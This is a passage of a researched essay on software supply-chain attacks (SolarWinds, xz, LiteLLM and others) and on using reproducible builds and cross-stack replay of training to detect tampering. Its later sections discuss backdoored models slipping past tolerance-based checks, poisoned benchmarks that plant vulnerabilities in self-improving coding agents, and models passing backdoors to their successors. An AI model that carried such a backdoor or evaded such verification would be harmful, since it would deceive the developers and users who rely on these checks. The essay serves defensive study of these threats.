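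XcodeGhost was an altered copy of Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, that circulated in 2015 and added malicious code to every app it built. Malwarebytes' *XcodeGhost malware infiltrates App Store* (2015) notes that official downloads were very slow in China, which made unofficial copies attractive. A researcher at Palo Alto Networks announced the discovery. Other companies and developers then scanned the App Store and found more infected apps, including WeChat, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Malware XcodeGhost Infects 39 iOS Apps*. MacRumors' *'XcodeGhost' Malware Attack in 2015 Impacted 128 Million iOS Users* (2021) reports that court documents later put the totals at more than 2,500 apps and 128 million users, but that Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the code to do harm.

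CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program that attackers ran on the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network management software. When a build of the Orion product began, the program replaced one source file with a backdoored version, then restored the original afterwards. The attackers had broken in by September 2019, according to Krebs on Security (2021). The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network. As many as 18,000 customers received the tampered updates, according to Vumetric's *'Sunspot' Malware Used to Insert Backdoor Into SolarWinds Product* (2021), but SecurityWeek reports that the attackers sent further malware to only a few hundred.

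In December 2022 somebody uploaded a malicious package named torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's nightly builds depended on a package of the same name in PyTorch's own index, but pip gave priority to the one on PyPI. The malicious package could upload files, including login keys, from a user's machine. PyTorch learned of it on 30 December and warned everyone who had used pip to install a nightly build for Linux in the previous five days. Stable releases were unaffected.

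The attacker behind the xz backdoor spent about three years becoming a trusted maintainer of the library. Part of the backdoor was in the source repository and part was only in the release archives. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins to some Debian machines were using too much processor time. He reported the cause in March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. The tampered versions had briefly entered several Linux distributions but reached few ordinary users.

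Two of the incidents from 2026 involved machine-learning packages. On 30 April, malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising training runs, appeared on PyPI. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* reports that they collected developers' credentials and published further infected packages, and attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account. Lightning AI, the library's developer, was still investigating the cause when it last updated its advisory on 12 May, and did not say how many victims there were (advisory reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026)).

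The other was LiteLLM, a library that lets programs call many companies' AI models in a single format. LiteLLM (2026) says its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version on 21 October. Researchers at the security company Upwind reported it first. The official source for that version was clean, and the package came from a repository the attacker had made, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary based partly on LiteLLM's early account. The package was on PyPI for less than two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, many of which may have been automated copies.

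### What each defence would have exposed

| Incident | What the attacker altered | Reproducible build | Full-source bootstrap | Source review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induc (2009) | A compiled library in Delphi | Yes, if the second machine was clean | Would have given a clean library, until an infected program ran | No |
| XcodeGhost (2015) | Copies of Xcode | Yes, if the second developer had Apple's copy | Only Apple had all the source | No |
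| SolarWinds (2020) | A source file, during the build | Yes, if the second server was clean | No | No |
| PyTorch nightly (2022) | A package on PyPI | Yes, though comparing hashes was enough | No | No |
| xz (2024) | Files in the repository and the release archive | Only by comparing builds from the two | No | Possible but unlikely |
| PyTorch Lightning (2026) | Packages on PyPI | Probably | No | Only of the published package |
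| LiteLLM (October 2026) | The release pipeline | Yes, in a rebuild from the official source | No | Only of the published package |

A second build can reveal tampering only if its environment doesn't contain the same malicious code. Two developers with the same altered copy of Xcode would have produced the same infected app, and a second SolarWinds server with the same malware would have produced the same output as the first. Only SolarWinds could have run this check, because Orion's source is closed.

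A full-source bootstrap would have made little difference because the compilers worked correctly in at least five of the seven incidents. The two exceptions involved tampering with Delphi and Xcode, which are proprietary, so users could not have built them from source.

In most cases, reviewers of the official source would have found nothing, because the attackers had left it clean. But some of the malware was easy to see in the published packages. According to Park's account, LiteLLM's packages contained Python files that were not in the official source, and a user could have found them by comparing the file lists.

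A rebuild also has to finish before people install the package. PyPI would have had to hold back LiteLLM's release until an independent builder confirmed it, or users would have had to wait before installing it. StageX already works this way by requiring two matching builds. Solarin and colleagues could reproduce few of the PyPI packages without attestations, so such a rule would currently block most legitimate packages on PyPI too.

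LiteLLM's signature was no help, because the pipeline signed whatever it had built.

### The xz release archive

An ordinary reproducible build would have missed the xz backdoor. Two builders who started from the same release archive would both have run the altered build script and got the same backdoored library. To catch it, builders would have had to compare the archive with the repository, or compare the libraries built from each.

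Comparing the files directly is hard because release archives usually contain many files that the repository does not. In xz 5.8.1, a later and clean release, one of these is a generated script of more than 26,000 lines. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, the Debian developer Otto Kekalainen examined whether a careful packager could have spotted the altered file in the backdoored release, and concluded that it was "not detectable with reasonable effort". The file looked like a standard component, and the only visible clue was a version number that a very experienced person might have thought too high.

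Julien Malka, a NixOS developer, proposed comparing the compiled results instead. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) built xz once from the release archive and once from a snapshot of the repository. If the release has not been tampered with, the generated files don't affect the result and the two libraries are identical.

The libraries built from the archive and the repository were also identical for the backdoored release, because the backdoor added itself only to builds for certain distributions, such as Debian and Fedora, and not to those for NixOS. When Malka changed the build so that the backdoor became active, the library from the archive was 258 KB and the one from the repository was 210 KB. The check should therefore have detected the backdoor at Debian, where users were at risk, although it would have raised no alarm at NixOS,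 where they were not. The title of Malka's article slightly overstates this result, as Malka acknowledges in a footnote.

NixOS used the release archive partly because of bootstrapping. Many projects compress their source with xz, so NixOS has to build xz very early. Building it from the repository requires Autoconf, a program that generates build scripts, and in NixOS Autoconf depends on xz. The archive already contains the generated scripts, so NixOS can build xz from it without Autoconf. live-bootstrap's rule against generated files would have helped only if its developers had also recognised the altered component and replaced it with a clean copy.

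Malka's comparison is vulnerable to the kind of attack Thompson described. The suspect xz unpacks source code for programs used in the second build, so in principle it could tamper with that build and make the results match. Malka thinks such an attack would be extremely complex, and the real backdoor did not do this.

A more thorough remedy is to make the archive reproducible, as the database project PostgreSQL does. Anyone can then regenerate the archive from the repository and compare hashes, which would have exposed the altered xz script even on systems where the backdoor was inactive. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues for this approach because it would let auditors spend their time on the real source. But each project has to adopt it separately, and it would not expose a backdoor that was entirely in the repository.

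Reproducible builds did help after the discovery. An analyst compared the xz library in Arch Linux's suspect package with the one in the repaired package and found the same instructions in both, so either both contained the backdoor or neither did. The conditions in the altered script suggested that neither did.

### The closest case to Thompson's attack

The Induc virus comes closest to a self-reproducing compiler backdoor. It made a development tool add hidden code to programs whose source was clean, and those programs passed the code on to other copies of the tool. Bitdefender reports that the virus deleted the altered library source after compiling it, so only the infected binary remained.

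Induc spread as an ordinary virus does, when someone ran an infected program on a machine that had Delphi. Thompson's backdoor instead reproduced by recognising a compiler's source and inserting itself into the new compiler. A programmer could remove Induc by recompiling the library from the original source, provided that no infected program ran afterwards, but Thompson's backdoor would have survived recompiling from clean source.

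CNCF's *XCodeGhost* classes XcodeGhost as a counterfeit tool. That description is better than Malwarebytes' "infecting a compiler", because the altered copies of Xcode added an extra library to each app and left the compiler program alone. The alteration also had no way to get into Apple's next version of Xcode.

The SolarWinds attackers used the other half of Thompson's idea. Their program recognised when the compiler was about to read the source of one particular product and changed that source first, much as Thompson's code targeted the login program. They also took care to avoid build errors, which would have led developers to investigate. But their program ran separately from the compiler, so a fresh server with the same compiler would have been clean.

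No confirmed attack by a hostile party has survived a rebuild of the compiler from clean source. The only backdoor of this kind known to have been installed outside a test is the one Thompson used on colleagues at Bell Labs. Grove and Vick quote a programmer's story about a compiler that kept putting hidden messages back into a researcher's program, but nobody has confirmed it.

### Stolen credentials or tampered compilers

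AI developers have good reason to worry about stolen credentials first. In October, attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to push and approve a malicious release of LiteLLM (Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*). Seven months earlier, other malicious versions had reached PyPI after attackers compromised a security scanner in the company's build process (LiteLLM, *Security townhall updates*). In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the AI company Mistral's, in a coordinated attack. In November, attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework package on PyPI and released two malicious versions within about half an hour (Fadilpašić (2026), in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

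These attacks take few resources and can be very damaging. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan et al., 2026) describes malware that stole credentials as soon as Python started. A server running LiteLLM may hold keys for every AI provider a company uses. An attacker who steals the right credentials from an AI developer might be able to copy model weights or change a training run directly, without a compiler backdoor.

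Compiler backdoors are worrying because they can go unnoticed for a long time and reach many users. People noticed the malicious LiteLLM release within two hours and the malicious PyTorch dependency within five days. Induc went unnoticed for months, and more than a year passed between the break-in at SolarWinds and the discovery of the backdoor. SolarWinds later acknowledged that two customer support inquiries had probably been related to the attack. SC Media describes these as missed opportunities to detect it sooner. The attackers reached thousands of organisations through a single build server, and Krebs on Security warned that the same method could work against many other software makers. A backdoor in the compiler on PyTorch's build machines could spread even further.

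Counting incidents also underestimates attacks that are hard to notice. Credential thieves send data out of the victim's network, which security companies can look for, whereas a good compiler backdoor might do nothing visible for years. Luck played a large part in finding even the known attacks. Freund found the xz backdoor because it slowed logins by about half a second. The malicious LiteLLM release in March came to light when a mistake in the malware crashed a researcher's computer, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. The public record therefore doesn't rule out compiler backdoors, but the difficulty of noticing them isn't evidence that they are common, because the same could be said of any undetectable attack.

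An attack's reach can also be a misleading measure of its harm. XcodeGhost affected 128 million people but caused no known harm, and the SolarWinds attackers never took further interest in most of the customers who installed the backdoor.

Protecting credentials should come first, partly because it also makes a compiler backdoor harder to plant. To tamper with a project's compiler, an attacker usually has to get into its build system, and a stolen token is an easy way in. After that, independent rebuilds offer the most protection for the money, since they would have exposed most of the incidents in the table.

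Bootstrapping then adds relatively little work, since a developer who already runs a second build can use a bootstrapped GCC for it. A match with the official build would rule out tampering with the compiler as well. Making the build of something like PyTorch reproducible is the hard part, and it is worth doing anyway.

### What guidance for AI developers asks of their builds

Official guidance focuses on the more common attacks. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published SP 800-218A, which adapts its general framework for secure software development to generative AI. SP 800-218A recommends tracking a model's provenance, including the libraries, frameworks and pipelines used to train it. The general framework also calls for separate, protected build environments and a way to verify each release. It mentions reproducible builds only as an example of how developers might secure their tools.

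In *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, its US counterpart CISA and agencies from other countries advise developers to monitor the security of their suppliers and to obtain software components from verified sources. This advice would have helped against XcodeGhost but not against xz, SolarWinds or LiteLLM, because in each of those three cases the malicious version came from the official source.

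The main industry framework, SLSA, grades how well a project protects its builds. At the third build level, an isolated service compiles the software and signs an attestation that the build's own steps cannot forge. The attestation is useful only if somebody checks that it lists the expected source. It also doesn't show that the compiler was free of backdoors.

LiteLLM's experience shows how hard it is to get even basic build security right. Dholakia and Jaffer's *April townhall updates* describes how, after the March attack, the company separated the stages of its build process, reduced the secrets available to each, and began to support independent verification of its releases. The October attackers got through several of these controls. LiteLLM has since switched to a signing method that does not need a stored key. This prevents key theft, but a compromised pipeline could still sign a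 malicious package.

None of this guidance covers tracing where a developer's compilers came from. NIST's recommendation comes closest, and a developer that already records which version of PyTorch was used to train a model could also record which compiler built PyTorch and what built that compiler.

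## Rebuilding and comparing trained models

Someone who suspects a compiler binary can rebuild it and compare the two files bit for bit. The same check works for a trained model if both runs use the same software, the same type of GPU and the same division of work. If the second run uses an independent stack, the weights almost always differ even when nothing is wrong. The tester then has to check whether the two models perform the same within some tolerance, and a backdoored model can easily pass this test. Recent research reduces these differences by making different hardware round numbers identically, though this slows the computation.

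### Repeating a run on the same stack

A training run draws random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, and a fixed seed makes it draw the same ones each time. Most of the remaining variation comes from the GPU. Thousands of threads each compute part of a sum, and if each adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions changes from run to run, which changes the rounding.

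Deterministic kernels always add partial sums in the same order. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists an overhead of only 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library. vLLM's *Reproducibility* also requires users to remove a fast attention library, set NCCL to use one fixed method for combining results from several GPUs, and forbid non-deterministic kernels.

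Reinforcement learning also needs repeatable inference, because the model learns from text that it generates during training. A server normally processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order of additions. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that keep this order fixed, and got identical output from 1,000 repeated runs. Generation took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long, according to Rhyner and colleagues. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep output identical when the number of GPUs that share a model changes.

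Developers already repeat training runs exactly to find faults. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues) describes a system at ByteDance that fingerprints the numbers in two training runs and finds the first point where they differ. The system has diagnosed more than twenty problems in production, including silent data corruption that existing checks had missed.

But a corrupted compiler would normally corrupt both runs in the same way, and the weights would still match. A developer could make the second run more informative by building PyTorch's core with a C++ compiler of different ancestry and keeping the same GPU kernels. Since the kernels do nearly all the arithmetic, the weights should still match, and a mismatch would be a reason to investigate both builds.

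### Why another stack gives different bits

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result again on the same machine, from reproducibility across different hardware. Several things prevent the second:

- Different hardware adds up long sums in different orders.
- Hardware can compute a × b + c with one rounding or with two, and compilers choose differently.
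- Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero. CPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs keep them by default.
- Each platform has its own random number generator, so the same seed produces different numbers.

GPUs from different makers can round the intermediate results of low-precision multiplications differently, so fixing the order of additions does not guarantee matching results. Speed tests like TorchInductor's also introduce variation.

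The layout of the cluster also affects the trained model. In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained small mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks called experts. Two runs with the same layout matched bit for bit. Runs with different layouts were equally good, but by the end their predictions differed about 80% as much as those of models trained from different random seeds. Changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount had the same effect.

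Xin traced the divergence to near-ties, where two experts have almost equal scores. A difference in the last digit can then change which expert receives the text, and the two runs learn different things. In 32-bit arithmetic, models without experts drifted only 12% as far as they would with a new seed, compared with 58% in 16-bit. These models had at most 117 million parameters, so the percentages may not hold for large models.

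Lower precision makes the problem worse. Rhyner and colleagues found that splitting a language model across four GPUs instead of two changed 18 times as many predictions in a 4-bit format as in a 16-bit one.

### Arithmetic that matches across hardware

The company Gensyn wrote a library, RepOps, that fixes the order of additions and all the other choices listed above. Donaghy and colleagues at Gensyn used it to train Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, on 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. An auditor can replay any step on a single NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary CPU and should get the same bits. Judging by the speed of the original run, replaying a step on one H100 would take about 15 minutes.

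The researchers report that training takes about five times as long as with optimised PyTorch, excluding the time spent on hashing. With a hash at every step, as in the actual run, it takes 6.7 times as long by their measurements.

Rhyner and colleagues' CertiSum takes less compute because it avoids rounding where it can. If the running total has enough digits to hold every intermediate sum exactly, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In the earlier three-digit example, a fourth digit would have given 100.8 in either order. The products of 4-bit numbers have so few digits that the usual 32-bit total was wide enough for at least 99.2% of the results in one test. CertiSum checks whether the total is wide enough and uses exact arithmetic to recompute any result it cannot certify. In a 200-step test, an eight-billion-parameter model came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Training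 steps took 12% to 60% longer at the larger input sizes tested, and up to 77% longer at the smaller ones.

With these methods, an auditor can check NVIDIA's closed compiler, ptxas, by its effect on training. If both machines use the same arithmetic, the auditor can repeat a training step from an NVIDIA cluster on hardware that doesn't use ptxas, and any difference in the results means something went wrong on one side. The auditor can also imitate NVIDIA's rounding on other hardware. According to *ReplayAudit* (2026), the system in *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on a CPU. This approach adds work for the auditor instead of slowing training.

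RepOps is proprietary, however, so auditors of Open-1B rely on the supplier's library that was used to train it. A backdoor in RepOps on every platform would appear in both the original run and the replay.

### Numbat, an independent training stack

*Numbat* (Tran and Dang, 2026) describes a training stack that shares no source code with PyTorch. Tran and Dang wrote it in the programming language Zig at CloudKites AI Lab in Australia. Numbat replaces Python, PyTorch and the hundreds of packages around them, including the code that computes gradients, updates weights, decodes images and combines results from several GPUs.

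Numbat still relies on CUDA on NVIDIA hardware, where it uses the company's driver, cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for some convolutions and NVRTC, a library that compiles GPU code while the program runs. Tampering with any of these could affect both Numbat and PyTorch. Numbat also has a GPU route that needs only a display driver, but the main published test ran on CUDA. Outsiders can't bootstrap Numbat because its source is closed, and the Zig compiler is self-hosting.

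For that test, Tran and Dang trained an object detector with 25.9 million parameters and compared it at five levels with Ultralytics, a widely used detector program that runs on PyTorch:

| Level | What they compared | Standard of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Each operation's gradient with a numerical estimate, and CPU results with GPU results | A tolerance of 0.0001 for gradients |
| Module | Larger components with the reference's output on fixed inputs | Known answers |
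| Step | Progress over one or a few updates on identical data | Identical gradients on one GPU and several; looser for the rest |
| Trajectory | Accuracy during training with a 30-epoch reference run on the same machine | No more than 20% below the reference |
| Outcome | The finished weights, scored by the reference's own program | The published score for this type of model |

The final model scored 0.4956 after 500 epochs (passes through the training data) on three consumer GPUs. The published score was 0.502.

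An early attempt without these checks had gone badly. Its accuracy stuck at about a fifth of the target for 43 epochs before anyone noticed, although nothing crashed and the loss kept falling. The comparison eventually exposed ten places where Numbat silently departed from the reference:

| Part of the training recipe | What Numbat did |
|---|---|
| Weight decay, which keeps weights small | Applied twice the intended amount |
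| Number format | Ran batch normalisation, a rescaling step, in 16 bits instead of 32 |
| Initial weights | Drew them from a range 2.45 times too wide |
| Loss scaling, which protects small 16-bit numbers | Let the scale collapse towards zero, which froze learning |
| Labels | Kept boxes that lay outside the combined training images |
| Parameter groups | Warmed up some normalisation weights on the wrong schedule |
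| Gradient clipping | Left out the limit on the size of each update |
| Averaged copy of the weights | Failed to update it after rejected steps |
| Evaluation | Used the wrong statistics, so the accuracy figure itself was unreliable |
| Random image changes | Gave all three GPUs the same ones |

All ten mistakes were unintentional, and some made others worse. The wide initial weights and the 16-bit normalisation together caused the collapse in loss scaling. Four of the mistakes had the same visible symptom, accuracy slightly below the reference from the first epoch, so no one could have told them apart by the final score alone.

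Tran and Dang changed Numbat to match PyTorch whenever the two stacks disagreed, which was sensible for reproducing a recipe. Someone checking PyTorch for tampering could not use that rule, because it would copy any corrupted behaviour into the second stack.

### What a tolerance lets through

Comparing two stacks would probably expose a corruption that damages training in general, such as a wrong gradient or a frozen update. For *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), Tran and Dang fine-tuned a small language model on 168,574 medical questions with both PyTorch and Numbat. The two stacks' losses matched to six decimal places before training and differed by 0.134% on average during it. The comparison exposed 17 faults. The most damaging, a mistake in how the text was laid out for the model, changed the loss by about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did.

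A model backdoor is much harder to find this way because it hardly changes the model's output on ordinary inputs. A corrupted stack could plant one without moving the average loss by 0.134%, let alone taking accuracy 20% below the reference. Tran and Dang warn that models with equal losses can compute different functions. In Xin's experiments, models trained with different layouts had nearly the same loss, yet their first choice of the next piece of text agreed only 69% of the time. A tester who compared such models directly would find so many harmless disagreements that a few caused by a backdoor would not stand out.

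Tolerances can also hide errors in a single kernel. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, planted nine typical AI mistakes in kernels, such as a missing square root. All nine passed the kind of check used in benchmarks for AI-written kernels, with a fixed input size and a loose tolerance. A stricter test with varied sizes caught all nine and raised no false alarms on 15 correct kernels. This test would still miss a kernel that misbehaves only when a rare trigger appears.

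Comparisons on fixed inputs are therefore more useful for detecting tampering than the final score, because fewer differences unrelated to tampering have accumulated. Even in these comparisons, a tiny difference can matter, as the DcL-BD attack showed.

### Replaying sampled steps

Replaying a few training steps from a saved checkpoint takes far less computation than retraining and allows a much tighter tolerance. After eight steps, the difference between Xin's runs with different layouts was about 25 million times smaller than the effect of a new seed, and most of the drift came later. A developer could save the state of a run, repeat the next few steps on a stack with different compilers and look for a difference too large to come from rounding.

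The number of replays needed depends on how many steps the corruption affects. If a compiler interferes with every step, one replay on a clean stack could reveal it. Interference with only a few is harder to find:

```
chance of missing it = (1 - share replayed) ^ (number of altered steps)

1% replayed,   1 altered step    ->  99%
1% replayed, 100 altered steps   ->  37%
1% replayed, 460 altered steps   ->   1%
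```

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) recorded a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replayed about 1% of steps. This slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by no more than 19%. It almost always detected undeclared training data in amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for a backdoor. But they spread the extra data evenly over the run. If an attacker could fit it all into one step, the replays would miss it about 99% of the time, although it is unclear whether one step could plant a lasting backdoor.

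Their system is designed to catch a dishonest trainer rather than a corrupted compiler. It captures the update step after the framework has converted it for the accelerator, then replays it alongside the training run. A backdoor in the converted program would also run in the replay, so the comparison would not detect it.

An outsider who distrusts the trainer needs further safeguards. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first commits to a set of checkpoints. An unpredictable random number then determines which segments the verifier repeats, and the verifier accepts small differences from rounding. Cryptographic proofs of training would remove the need to repeat any training, but according to *OVIG* (2026) they still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

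A developer checking its own tools can skip most of this, since it already has the data and the checkpoints. It mainly needs a second stack. That stack is slow, but replaying only short segments of training keeps the run time manageable.

### Extending reproducible builds to AI systems

In June 2026, Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, proposed treating training as a build that others can repeat. Copyleft licences require people who distribute a program to share its source. Hatta argues that this achieves little for AI unless outsiders can also confirm that the published ingredients produce the published model. The proposal has seven requirements:

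1. List every input, including the exact training data and a hash of the toolchain.
2. Make training deterministic, or state a tolerance and a statistical test for it.
3. Specify the hardware, or supply software that removes its effect on the result.
4. Have independent organisations repeat the work and publish hashes.
5. Keep a signed log of every change that a self-improving system makes to itself.
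6. Ensure that the system remains reproducible after such changes.
7. Keep the cost affordable.

Hatta presents the sixth as a research goal that no existing design is known to meet.

Cost is the main objection. NixOS's whole bootstrap took about 17 hours on one machine, while Open-1B, a small model by current standards, used 48 GPUs for a month. Hatta accepts that requiring full reproducibility of a trillion-parameter model would not be meaningful for most organisations at 2026 prices. He therefore proposes starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild only samples of a larger run. This answers much of the objection, since the sampled replays already described cost a small fraction of what a full run does. Training data is a separate obstacle, because many collections contain personal or copyrighted material that developers can't legally pass on.

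The proposal also has a gap that bootstrappable builds would fill. It requires a hash of the toolchain but no account of where the toolchain came from, so matching results would not rule out a shared compiler backdoor.

### Models as build tools

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so coding models are part of how software gets built. Nobody can audit these models the way they would audit a compiler, because the weights have no readable source and no chain of small programs builds them from a 357-byte seed.

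Several writers have compared this with Thompson's backdoor. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* likens weights to code that no programmer wrote and nobody can fully read, in which anyone able to change the file could plant a backdoor. The essay concludes that people need better ways to work out what a network computes. It also notes that a backdoored compiler could tamper with the disassembler used to inspect it, whereas an AI system is unlikely to be able to hide its weights in this way for the foreseeable future. This difference is of limited help to defenders while the weights remain unreadable.

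A closer parallel is a coding agent that improves its own software by trying a set of benchmark tasks and changing itself according to the results. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), researchers poisoned the benchmarks to introduce vulnerabilities into such agents. Unlike Thompson's code, which worked the same way every time, the attack depended on factors the attacker did not control, including the agent's method of improving itself and the underlying model's disposition. The researchers expect that the root of trust in many such systems will no longer be human.

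Thompson's compiler inserted an exact copy of the backdoor into each new compiler. A model usually affects its successor less directly, by writing some of the training code or by producing and filtering training data, so a backdoor would have to survive that process and then be learned again. A successor that starts from the older model's weights is the closest case to a compiler, because it inherits everything in them that further training does not remove.

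Unlike Thompson's compiler, a coding model normally produces source code, where a reviewer can in principle find a backdoor. A bootstrapped compiler will then translate that source faithfully. The difficulty is the amount of code to review, as with the Rust version of Bun.

Diverse double-compiling has no direct equivalent for coding models, because a request for a program has no single correct answer. Two models without backdoors will write different code. A team could run both programs and compare their behaviour, but Tran and Dang cite older research in which separately written versions of a program shared mistakes. Models trained on much of the same public code might also make the same mistakes.

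Deterministic inference would at least let others regenerate the code from the same weights, prompt and software, so they could confirm that nobody had altered it afterwards. But a backdoored model would reproduce its backdoor each time. For now, developers can treat a model like an unknown contributor, recording which model wrote each change and reviewing the code before it reaches the build.
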